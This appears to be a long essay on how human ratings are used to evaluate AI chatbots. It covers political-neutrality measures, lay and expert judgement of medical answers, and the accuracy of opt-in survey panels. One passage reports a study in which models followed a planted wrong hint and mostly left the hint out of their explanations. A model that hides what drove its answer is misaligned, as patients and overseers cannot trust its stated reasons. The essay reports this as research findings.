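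Grok's appeal to each side also varied widely by issue, which the average doesn't show. In PARETO, its answers appealed more to the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and more to the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. The Washington Post's test of Grok 4.3 in 2026 found a similar mixture. The Decoder reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model and took only right-leaning positions on trans rights, but still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

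Finally, the slant survey asked people which way an answer leaned, while PARETO asked people whether they approved of it. Conservatives gave Grok and GPT the same score, 0.60, and gave Claude a higher one. The gap between liberals and conservatives is smaller for Grok than for GPT only because liberals scored Grok lower, at 0.61 against 0.72. Liberals may dislike an answer even if readers place it on the left, perhaps because it is blunt. PARETO is therefore weak evidence that Grok has become neutral in the slant researchers' sense. To separate the explanations, someone would have to test the same version of Grok in both surveys.

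### Can approval reward the wrong answer?

The formula for maximum equal approval does not include accuracy. Suppose a balanced answer on carbon taxes scores 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, and adding an accurate finding about the cost of climate damage changes the scores to 0.60 and 0.71. Both versions are on the frontier, because each does better with one side. The rule selects the version without the finding, since its gap is 0.01 instead of 0.11. It would also reject an added insult to conservatives that changed the scores by the same amounts.

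Stray and colleagues reply that readers also dislike weak arguments from their own side and misleading ones from the other, so seeking approval from both sides should push answers towards the facts. They present this as a hypothesis. Their study covered only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. An earlier plan, in Stray's *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), included factual questions with widely agreed answers, which would have tested the hypothesis directly.

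The comments give some reason for doubt. Among people who strongly disliked a default answer, 26% complained that it ignored their perspective or the context in the prompt, a category that includes correcting or dismissing the question's premise. Yet correcting a false premise is sometimes the right thing to do. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on interviews with senior experts to set editorial standards for neutrality, which require an answer to correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, whatever readers think of it. These standards protect unwelcome facts better than an approval score does, but they again leave a small group to decide where the middle lies, which the slant researchers had hoped to avoid.

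False balance is harder to detect. About one in ten of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer accused it of treating unequal positions as equal. That is only around 15 comments from some 3,700 readings, but the low number is weak evidence that false balance is rare. Readers who do not know that the evidence favours one side have no reason to object to an answer that presents the sides as evenly matched, and may well approve of it.

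Evasive answers are a problem here, as they were for the slant scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of a response that lists facts about both sides and ends by saying that the subject remains a significant debate. PARETO offers more protection than a slant score does, because an evasive answer has to win approval, not just avoid seeming slanted. But the instructions for writing the balanced answer also rule out a verdict, and only 3% of comments praised its evidence.

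The definition also depends on who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold and leave out fringe ones, but would present the case for a flat earth to a user who believes in it, in the hope that the better arguments win. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* asks who would decide what is fringe, and warns that people could manipulate the measure to promote extreme views. Stray and colleagues discuss the option of deciding by group size. If an answer has room for k positions, any group that agrees closely and makes up at least 1/k of the population gets represented. With five positions, a group needs 20% of the population, but with two, as in PARETO, it needs half.

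Once a position counts as a side, it has the same influence as any other, even if 20% of people hold it and 80% hold the opposite. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, who are often less powerful. They also answer the objection that neutrality favours the status quo by arguing that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. They accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure, and leave the exceptions to future work.

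## Medical answers: what lay raters can and cannot judge

Stray and colleagues left factual questions out of PARETO, so their ratings can't show what happens when an answer is wrong and the reader doesn't know it. Patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong, because they ask about things they don't know and can't easily check. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Health was also the most common subject in HUMAINE's conversations, so public leaderboards already include many judgements of medical advice.

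### Doctors' answers against GPT-3's

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT and far weaker than current models. Four doctors marked the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

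One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a tube that drains the air. GPT-3 said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its reply sounds sensibly cautious, and a reader who doesn't know the condition has no reason to reject it.

In the main experiment, 96 people from Prolific's panel each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. The software picked the answers at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants said whether each answer was valid and rated it on five-point scales. They also imagined having asked their own doctor the question, and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice or seek medical attention.

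| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

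Readers accepted most of the low-accuracy answers and were nearly as willing to follow them as the accurate ones. None of the differences between the two kinds of AI answer was statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

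Readers may have noticed some difference in accuracy, since they rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. With about 320 ratings for each group, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every rating were independent. But the ratings covered only 30 answers in each group, and several ratings of one answer provide less information than ratings of several answers. The two groups also answered different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

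Even if the gap is real, it is too small to be much use for ranking models. Suppose that 90% of model A's answers are accurate and 70% of model B's, and that readers accept accurate and inaccurate answers at the rates in the table. They would call this share of each model's answers valid:

A: (0.90 × 95%) + (0.10 × 87%) = 94.2%

B: (0.70 × 95%) + (0.30 × 87%) = 92.6%

A 20-point lead in accuracy shrinks to 1.6 points in the ratings. With 1,000 independent ratings of each model, the margin of error on that gap would be about 2.2 points, and a modest difference in how clearly the models write could reverse the lead.

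The stated source of an answer affected trust more than its accuracy did. In a third experiment, 100 people saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. Accurate AI answers scored 4.55 for trust under the doctor label and 4.10 under the AI label. This difference of 0.45 is more than twice the 0.20 difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers in the main experiment. The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the inaccurate answers.

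The doctors' marks are an unreliable standard, though. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy, although "maybe" only meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. The four doctors also knew they were marking an AI's answers. Six other doctors, who marked answers for Shekar and colleagues without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and readers may have been right to accept them.

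Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models, which can still make things up. The 44% figure certainly doesn't carry over, but readers will probably still have trouble spotting mistakes, because a newer model's mistakes are likely to be at least as well written as GPT-3's.

### The Oxford trial

Shekar's participants only read answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether people make better medical decisions when they can talk to a chatbot. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

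Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended responses, listed the conditions each scenario could plausibly describe. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024, with each group balanced to resemble the national population. They randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each person completed one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. A Prolific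 sample may not represent the UK, but random assignment still makes the comparison fair.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its success rate was at most about 48%. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right care. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

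On their own, the models were nearly perfect at naming conditions, so most of the problem with that task arose in the exchange between model and user. The models were much less reliable at choosing care, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much went missing at each stage.

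| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop has a lot to do with what users typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to get emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, although the scenario describes a bleed around the brain.

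A rater who saw only the second conversation might well approve of the answer, because it is reasonable advice for a migraine and nothing in the text shows that a detail is missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes standard medical tests, in which someone has already turned the patient's problem into a well-described case. It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first.

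The second drop is larger. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Some users relied on the chatbot's manner, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Raters in other subjects also respond to confidence.

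Part of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours long lists, and a model asked for relevant conditions probably names more than the average of 1.33 that users gave. The scoring could explain why the control group outperformed the chatbot users only if the control group also wrote longer lists.

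### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues first tried MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams, as a simpler way to predict these results. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the success rate among users was below 20%.

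The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge who consults one of the three chatbots. These simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, considerably better than the real participants.

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Human results varied much more. When the simulated success rate on care was 30 points higher in one scenario than in another, the human rate was only about six to ten points higher, and for two of the three models the relationship was within the margin of error. Simulated and human success rates for naming conditions showed no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, a moderate relationship could have gone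 undetected, but developers who relied on this simulation would have greatly overestimated how well people would do.

GPT-4o is probably a poor stand-in for real patients because it writes clear, complete messages and understands the replies. A simulated user that forgets to mention that a headache came on suddenly might be more realistic, but its designer would first have to know what real patients leave out.

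### Approval, correctness and better decisions

The two studies measured different things. Shekar and colleagues asked what people think of an answer and had doctors judge whether it was correct. Bean and colleagues measured whether people did better with a chatbot than without one. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as in this invented example:

| | Readers who approve of the answers | Answers that doctors judge correct | Users who choose the right care |
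|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 78% | 41% |
| Model Y | 76% | 94% | 45% |
| Model Z | 70% | 87% | 56% |
| No chatbot | – | – | 46% |

Model X writes warm, fluent answers, and readers miss its mistakes. Model Y is almost always correct, but it lists six possible illnesses and leaves the user to choose. Model Z asks two questions before giving one clear instruction. Readers who want an immediate answer give it lower ratings, yet its users make the best decisions. A public leaderboard would rank X first, even though X's users do worse than people without a chatbot.

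For vague symptoms, *CARE-Bench* recommends asking targeted questions and adding brief safety precautions, instead of mixing self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions in one long reply. Model Z's behaviour is close to this recommendation.

In a survey after the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming conditions. They had no way of knowing they had done worse, since each had seen only their own results.

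Choosing the right care in a made-up scenario doesn't necessarily lead to better health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured treatment outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's users were trained clinical officers, so the result is weak evidence about patients who consult a chatbot on their own. But it does show that good advice may not measurably improve health, especially when treatment rarely fails anyway.

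Medical training may help people get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, another randomised trial, 34 students with access to a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. But the cases were also harder than those used by Bean and colleagues, who deliberately chose common conditions, for which an ordinary web search works well. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions might give different results.

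### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. A model that asks about missing symptoms without prompting could reduce the first loss considerably. Reducing the second loss depends on whether the model can communicate one recommendation clearly, which a higher exam score doesn't guarantee.

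Newer models can also give explanations that leave out where an answer came from. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 MedQA questions. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

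Patients suggest possible causes to a model, as when an Oxford participant asked whether the symptoms could be related to stress. If the model adopts such a suggestion and gives medical reasons for it, a lay reader can't tell from the explanation that the idea came from the patient. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this risk, because its hints were explicitly presented as the correct answer, and patients don't usually give a model the answer.

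Other results suggest some recent tools still give poor advice about where to seek care, even when user confusion plays no part. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failure rates to test design. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but a reader would have had little chance of spotting the errors in these answers.

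### What patients are right to judge

Defenders of lay ratings can reply that accuracy is only one part of a good answer. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of studies in health care, lists clarity and relevance alongside accuracy and completeness. It defines clarity partly as whether the intended audience can easily understand the text. For advice to patients, that audience is the public, and lay raters may judge clarity better than doctors do.

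Shekar's results support this. Readers found the doctors' HealthTap answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, and some were muddled, with typing errors and unexplained abbreviations. An expert who looked only for factual errors might have missed that problem.

Patients can also distinguish between clarity and accuracy, at least in general. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one hospital department, patients gave chatbots' answers a median of 5 for comprehensibility and 4 for medical accuracy. But the survey didn't test whether patients could find the wrong answer among ten, which is harder than being sceptical of the answers in general.

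Tone and trust matter because advice works only if people follow it. In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust affected whether people followed health advice. In early 2024, they surveyed 281 Americans who had used both chatbots and search engines for health questions. Chatbots provoked fewer negative feelings, but respondents considered search engines more useful. This matches a finding by Bean and colleagues later that year that a control group, mostly using search, named more of the right conditions than chatbot users did. The match may be a coincidence, but experienced users might judge a tool's usefulness better than they judge a single answer.

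Trust makes people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good, so a higher rating for tone is a reason for concern if a model's answers are wrong. Evaluators could therefore have doctors check the answers first, then ask the public which of the correct ones are clearest.

Even then, it is easier to say that an answer is clear than to act on it. The Oxford participants lost much of the information after the right condition had appeared on their screens, and a question about clarity might not have revealed this. Asking readers what they would do next, and comparing their choices with the doctors', would test understanding directly. This need not take participants longer or cost researchers much more. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, the same as Prolific pays for a HUMAINE comparison, although they also needed seven doctors to write and check the scenarios.

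## Who is asked: opt-in panels, probability panels and weighting

Prolific's opt-in panel supplied the raters for HUMAINE, PARETO and both medical studies. The table shows how five of the projects found, balanced and paid their raters.

| | Raters | Quotas | Weighting | Countries | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | None | Rarer battles count more | Any | None |
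| HUMAINE | Prolific | Age, ethnicity, politics | Age, ethnicity, politics | US, UK | £2.25 |
| Slant study | US adults or US AI users (accounts differ) | Unclear | Unclear | US | Unclear |
| PARETO | Prolific | 45% conservative, 15% moderate, 40% liberal | Each side averaged separately | US | $2.25, or $3.00 for conservatives |
| Oxford medical trial | Prolific | Groups balanced to resemble the population | Random assignment to groups | UK | £2.25 |

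If Prolific's members like long, thorough answers more than most people do, every study that recruits there will show the same preference, and the agreement between the studies will look like independent confirmation. Recruiting raters from another source, ideally a probability panel, would provide a check.

### Panels with a random draw

A survey organisation usually builds a probability panel by drawing home addresses at random and writing to invite the residents to take surveys regularly. Nobody can sign up uninvited. Searches covering AmeriSpeak and KnowledgePanel in the United States and LISS in the Netherlands found no study in which members of a probability panel rated answers from different models. Such a study may exist, particularly on another panel.

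Researchers have used these panels to ask about chatbots. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 5,057 Americans about them in July 2023. In 2024, the Associated Press asked 1,019 AmeriSpeak members about AI and election information (Swenson, *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*). AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, asked 1,220 members of LISS whether they would seek voting advice from a chatbot, and 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 KnowledgePanel members in March 2026 which AI services they used.

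*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) describes the closest thing to a rating, an Elon University survey of 500 chatbot users. The polling company SSRS drew them from its own probability panel in January 2025. Of these users, 76% were satisfied with the models' overall performance and 70% with their accuracy, but only 47% were satisfied with how carefully the models followed human ethics. Another 28% didn't know how to answer the ethics question, a result similar to the many ties on HUMAINE's question about trust.

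These figures cannot replace ratings of particular answers, because respondents were thinking of different conversations, often with different models, and their satisfaction doesn't reflect errors they never noticed. Elon asked roughly half the sample whether wrong information from a chatbot had led them into a significant mistake or bad decision, and 23% said yes. People who had made such a mistake without realising it would have said no.

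### Where the margin of error comes from

The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which ran the Elon survey, reports a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. Reproducing it starts with the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, which is p(1 − p) if a share p of the population would say yes. The variance is largest when opinion is evenly split, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging 500 answers divides the variance by 500.

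Weighting then increases it, because a few people with large weights can move the result. The survey's design effect is 1.37, the same kind of factor that measured the cost of repeated ratings in the slant study. The square root of the variance gives the typical error, and a range of 1.96 typical errors either way covers the truth in 95% of samples:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.37 / 500) = 0.051, or 5.1 points

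With equal weights, the margin would have been 4.4 points. The 500 weighted respondents provide about as much information as 365 equally weighted ones.

The same formula, run backwards, gives approximate design effects for the other surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported margin | Margin with equal weights | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023 | 5,057 | 1.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 |
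| Associated Press, 2024 | 1,019 | 4.0 points | 3.1 points | 1.7 |
| Elon, 2025 | 500 | 5.1 points | 4.4 points | 1.4 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 2,021 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 |

Part of Pew's design effect comes from its deliberate choice to interview extra Hispanic, Black and Asian men. Pew did this to learn more about them, then gave them smaller weights to match their share of the population.

The samples are also too small to rank models. Only 9% of Elon's users, about 45 people, had used Claude, so their satisfaction with it would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

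For an opt-in sample, the formula measures the same random variation only if people with the same weight are equally likely to take part. Researchers can't verify that from the sample alone, so they have to compare the results with known facts from other sources.

### How accurate each kind of sample is

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* is based on surveys of 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021, with about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. The researchers asked all six samples the same questions, on subjects including smoking, health, work and voting, and compared the answers with 28 benchmark figures from government surveys and official records.

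If the official figure is 47% and a survey finds 42%, the absolute error is 5 points. The researchers averaged these errors first over the possible answers to each question and then over the 28 questions. The average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 points for the probability panels. With 5,000 respondents, chance alone would produce an average error well below one point, so most of the error in both kinds of sample has other causes.

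Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that opt-in samples were much less accurate for some groups than for others. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, their average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups on the probability panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples were off by only 2.6 points, nearly as accurate as the probability panels.

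Probability panels have weaknesses too. They overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while all three opt-in samples came within 3 points. People who vote and volunteer are apparently more willing to join a panel and stay on it. In Pew's 2023 survey, 86% of the invited panel members responded, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it.

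It is unclear how far these results apply to Prolific, because opt-in panels differ and Pew does not name the companies it tested. Verasight, a survey company, put Pew's questions to its own panel. Enns, Goranson and colleagues report on the company's website that this panel was more accurate than all three of Pew's opt-in samples. Verasight has an obvious interest in that result, but Pew's three samples also differed from one another, with errors between 5.0 and 6.4 points.

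### What weighting cannot repair

Pew's figures are already weighted. The opt-in companies filled quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and the researchers then weighted all six samples in the same way. The opt-in samples still had an average error of 5.8 points.

In the example of the leftover rice, weighting by age put answer A at 52%. That estimate treats the older people in the sample as typical of all older adults. Suppose they are typical of only half, and the other half would never join a panel:

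| Group | Share of population | Prefer A | On the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| 55 and over, like panel members | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| 55 and over, unlike panel members | 20% | 25% | No |

The true share who prefer A is

(0.60 × 60%) + (0.20 × 40%) + (0.20 × 25%) = 36% + 8% + 5% = 49%

so B is the public's choice, although the weighted survey names A as the winner. The error is the missing group's share of the population multiplied by how much its opinion differs from that of the people who stand in for it. Here that is 0.20 × 15 points, or 3 points.

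The survey's own data contain no sign of the problem. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error around 52% is about three points, so the range includes the true figure. With 10,000 from the same panel, the margin shrinks to about one point and the range excludes the true figure, so the larger survey gives readers more confidence in the wrong winner.

An unrepresentative panel may get the order of closely matched models wrong, but it usually will not reverse a large lead. A's estimated share is 2 points above an even split, so the result would reverse if support for A were more than 10 points lower among the missing fifth than among older panel members. If A's estimated share were 60%, the gap would have to be more than 50 points, which is impossible when only 40% of older panel members prefer A.

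Pew's results for people over 65 suggest that older panel members may represent their generation better than in this example. But the official benchmarks cover matters such as jobs, benefits and health. Older people who take online surveys could differ more from those who don't in their familiarity with technology than on these matters.

There is direct evidence of such a difference on Prolific. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults there in December 2025 and found that 92.7% had used a chatbot. It cites a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that put the UK figure at 58%. The gap is about 35 percentage points, even though the Prolific sample was designed to match the population on age, gender and region.

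That fourth characteristic probably affects ratings. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting information from them, depending on the subject, and rated them nearly 19 points higher on a 100-point scale from harmful to beneficial. Respondents did not compare answers, so the survey can't show whether regular users also prefer different models from other people.

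Researchers could weight the sample by chatbot use as well. To bring the share of users down to 58%, they would need to give each of the 146 people who had not knowingly used a chatbot a weight of about 5.8, and each user about 0.63. The design effect would be about 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of 720 respondents. The 146 people, who take surveys online for money, would still have to represent everyone in Britain who has never tried a chatbot, including people who rarely go online.

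Adjusting for more characteristics can still help. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* surveyed 1,370 Americans from opt-in panels in November 2024. It adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education, region and party, and also balanced recruitment by which social media platforms people used. It estimated that 47% of adults had used a language model, compared with 52% in Elon's probability sample two months later. The adjusted figure was at least plausible, though the questions differed slightly and Rethink Priorities warns that its sample may still be too tech-savvy.

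Weighting also depends on people telling the truth about who they are. If someone who is neither young nor Hispanic claims to be both, a larger weight for young Hispanic adults increases the error.

### People who click through surveys for the money

Survey researchers call people "bogus respondents" when they make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to collect the reward. In Pew's 2021 comparison, 8% of the opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. The share was 15% among those who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 1% to 2% in every group on the probability panels. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in samples reported receiving at least three of four government benefits, but only 0.1% of adults do.

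Pew Research Center suspects that many of these people lie about their age and ethnicity to qualify for surveys. The menu for birth year may also have encouraged people to claim to be young, since recent years were at the top and took less scrolling. This could explain why the results for older people were so accurate. Quotas can encourage people to lie about their ethnicity, because a study that has enough White respondents may still accept Hispanic ones.

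Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans, carried out in November 2024:

- Trap questions asked about things almost nobody has done. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist.
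- An automated service, Sentry, tested people before the survey for careless answers, pasted text and duplicate internet addresses.
- The third method kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial file of registered voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
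| Average advantage of an option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Trap questions worked about as well as Sentry on these measures while removing far fewer people. Sentry did slightly better on written answers, cutting the share of irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-generated text from 12% to 5%, while the traps cut it to 7%. Voter-file matching was worse than doing nothing. About half the sample declined to give their details, and most of them seem to have been real people who valued their privacy.

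Cleaner data did not always give a more accurate result. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied, although Trump had actually led by two points. After Sentry's screening, Harris was six points ahead. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but this had been hidden because a disproportionate share of the bogus respondents said they had voted for Trump. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents name the winner, as they had favoured Joe Biden when an earlier survey asked about 2020.

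Bogus respondents do less damage in a blind comparison of two models. They can't pick the famous name because they don't see one, and if the software randomises which answer comes first, a habit of choosing the first option helps both models equally. Suppose 60% of genuine raters prefer A and 18% of all raters choose without reading. The recorded share is

(0.82 × 60%) + (0.18 × 50%) = 58.2%

A still wins, but its lead on the Elo-type scale falls from 70 points to about 57. If the careless raters mostly claim to be young, young people's preferences will look weaker than they are.

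Questions about rare reactions are much more vulnerable. If 1% of genuine raters consider an answer dangerous and 8% of all raters say yes to everything, the survey will show about 9%. Opt-in polls have produced alarming headlines this way. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 said that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew tried to replicate the result with a probability sample, it found 3%.

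### Raters who are, or use, an AI

Trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to space, catch people who answer without reading. An AI program processes every word and can infer that it should answer no. Sean Westwood, one of the three researchers who conducted the slant study, warned in a 2025 PNAS paper that AI programs can complete online surveys and pass the usual checks.

Open enrolment makes such fraud profitable. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, then its head of survey methods, gives the example of someone who runs five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 each, and earns $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's probability panel has a single account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 for each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month. Limiting each invited member to one account prevents one person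 from posing as hundreds, though a member could still consult a chatbot.

Genuine participants also get help from AI. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed users of a popular platform for recruiting research participants and found that 34% had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Mercer classed only 1% of written answers in the 2024 survey as probably AI-generated, but that figure covers a single question rather than whether people had ever used AI this way. Mercer also caught only text in an obvious AI style, so the true share was probably higher.

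An AI rater may distort a rating study more than a careless person does. People who choose without reading pull a blind comparison towards 50%, while a program could consistently favour one style. If 52% of genuine raters prefer A, and one rater in ten is a program that picks A only 10% of the time, A's recorded share is (0.90 × 52%) + (0.10 × 10%), or 47.8%, and B wins. The result reported as the public's preference would then partly reflect the program's preference.

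HUMAINE's check for pasted text makes simple copying harder, but a program that types one character at a time could avoid it. PARETO collected written explanations as well as scores, so researchers can look for suspiciously similar wording. Neither method could identify a participant who reads two answers, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on its choice.

### The case for opt-in panels

A probability panel would be hard to use for a leaderboard. Paying participants £2.25 for each of HUMAINE's 23,978 comparisons cost about £54,000. At Pew's average of $11 per survey, the same number would cost about $264,000, plus the expense of recruiting people by post. If each person made one comparison, HUMAINE would need nearly five times as many respondents as Pew's July 2023 survey had. It would also need more respondents as companies released new models, and Prolific's opt-in panel can supply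 them within a day.

The task is also demanding. A HUMAINE comparison takes about 15 minutes, while a survey question about satisfaction with chatbots takes a few seconds. If a probability panel invited people to do the comparison, those who dislike typing or distrust AI might refuse more often, and the panel would lose some of the advantage of random selection.

The best argument for opt-in panels is that they can rank models correctly even when their percentages are wrong. Suppose panel members approve of 80% of model A's answers and 75% of model B's, while the public would approve of 72% and 67%. Both of the panel's percentages are 8 points too high, but A's 5-point lead is correct.

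The argument fails if whatever makes people join a panel also changes which model they prefer. Experienced users may want a short answer, while beginners need the steps explained. A panel with few beginners would then favour a model that gives short answers, and this error would not cancel out.

Pew Research Center accepts that opt-in polls can match probability polls when they measure the opinion of all adults on a single topic, but considers them unreliable for young adults and for rare views or behaviours. So an opt-in panel is probably adequate for telling a strong model from a weak one. A claim that young adults rank two similar models in the opposite order to everyone else needs better evidence.

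A small probability survey could test this at modest cost. If 1,000 members of a probability panel and 1,000 Prolific members compared the same two sets of answers, the margin of error on the difference between the two results would be about 4.4 points, assuming equal weights. That is too wide to check a close ranking but narrow enough to reveal a large bias in the opt-in panel. Repeating the test on a few pairs of models would show whether the bias always favours the same kind of answer.

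### All adults or the people who use chatbots

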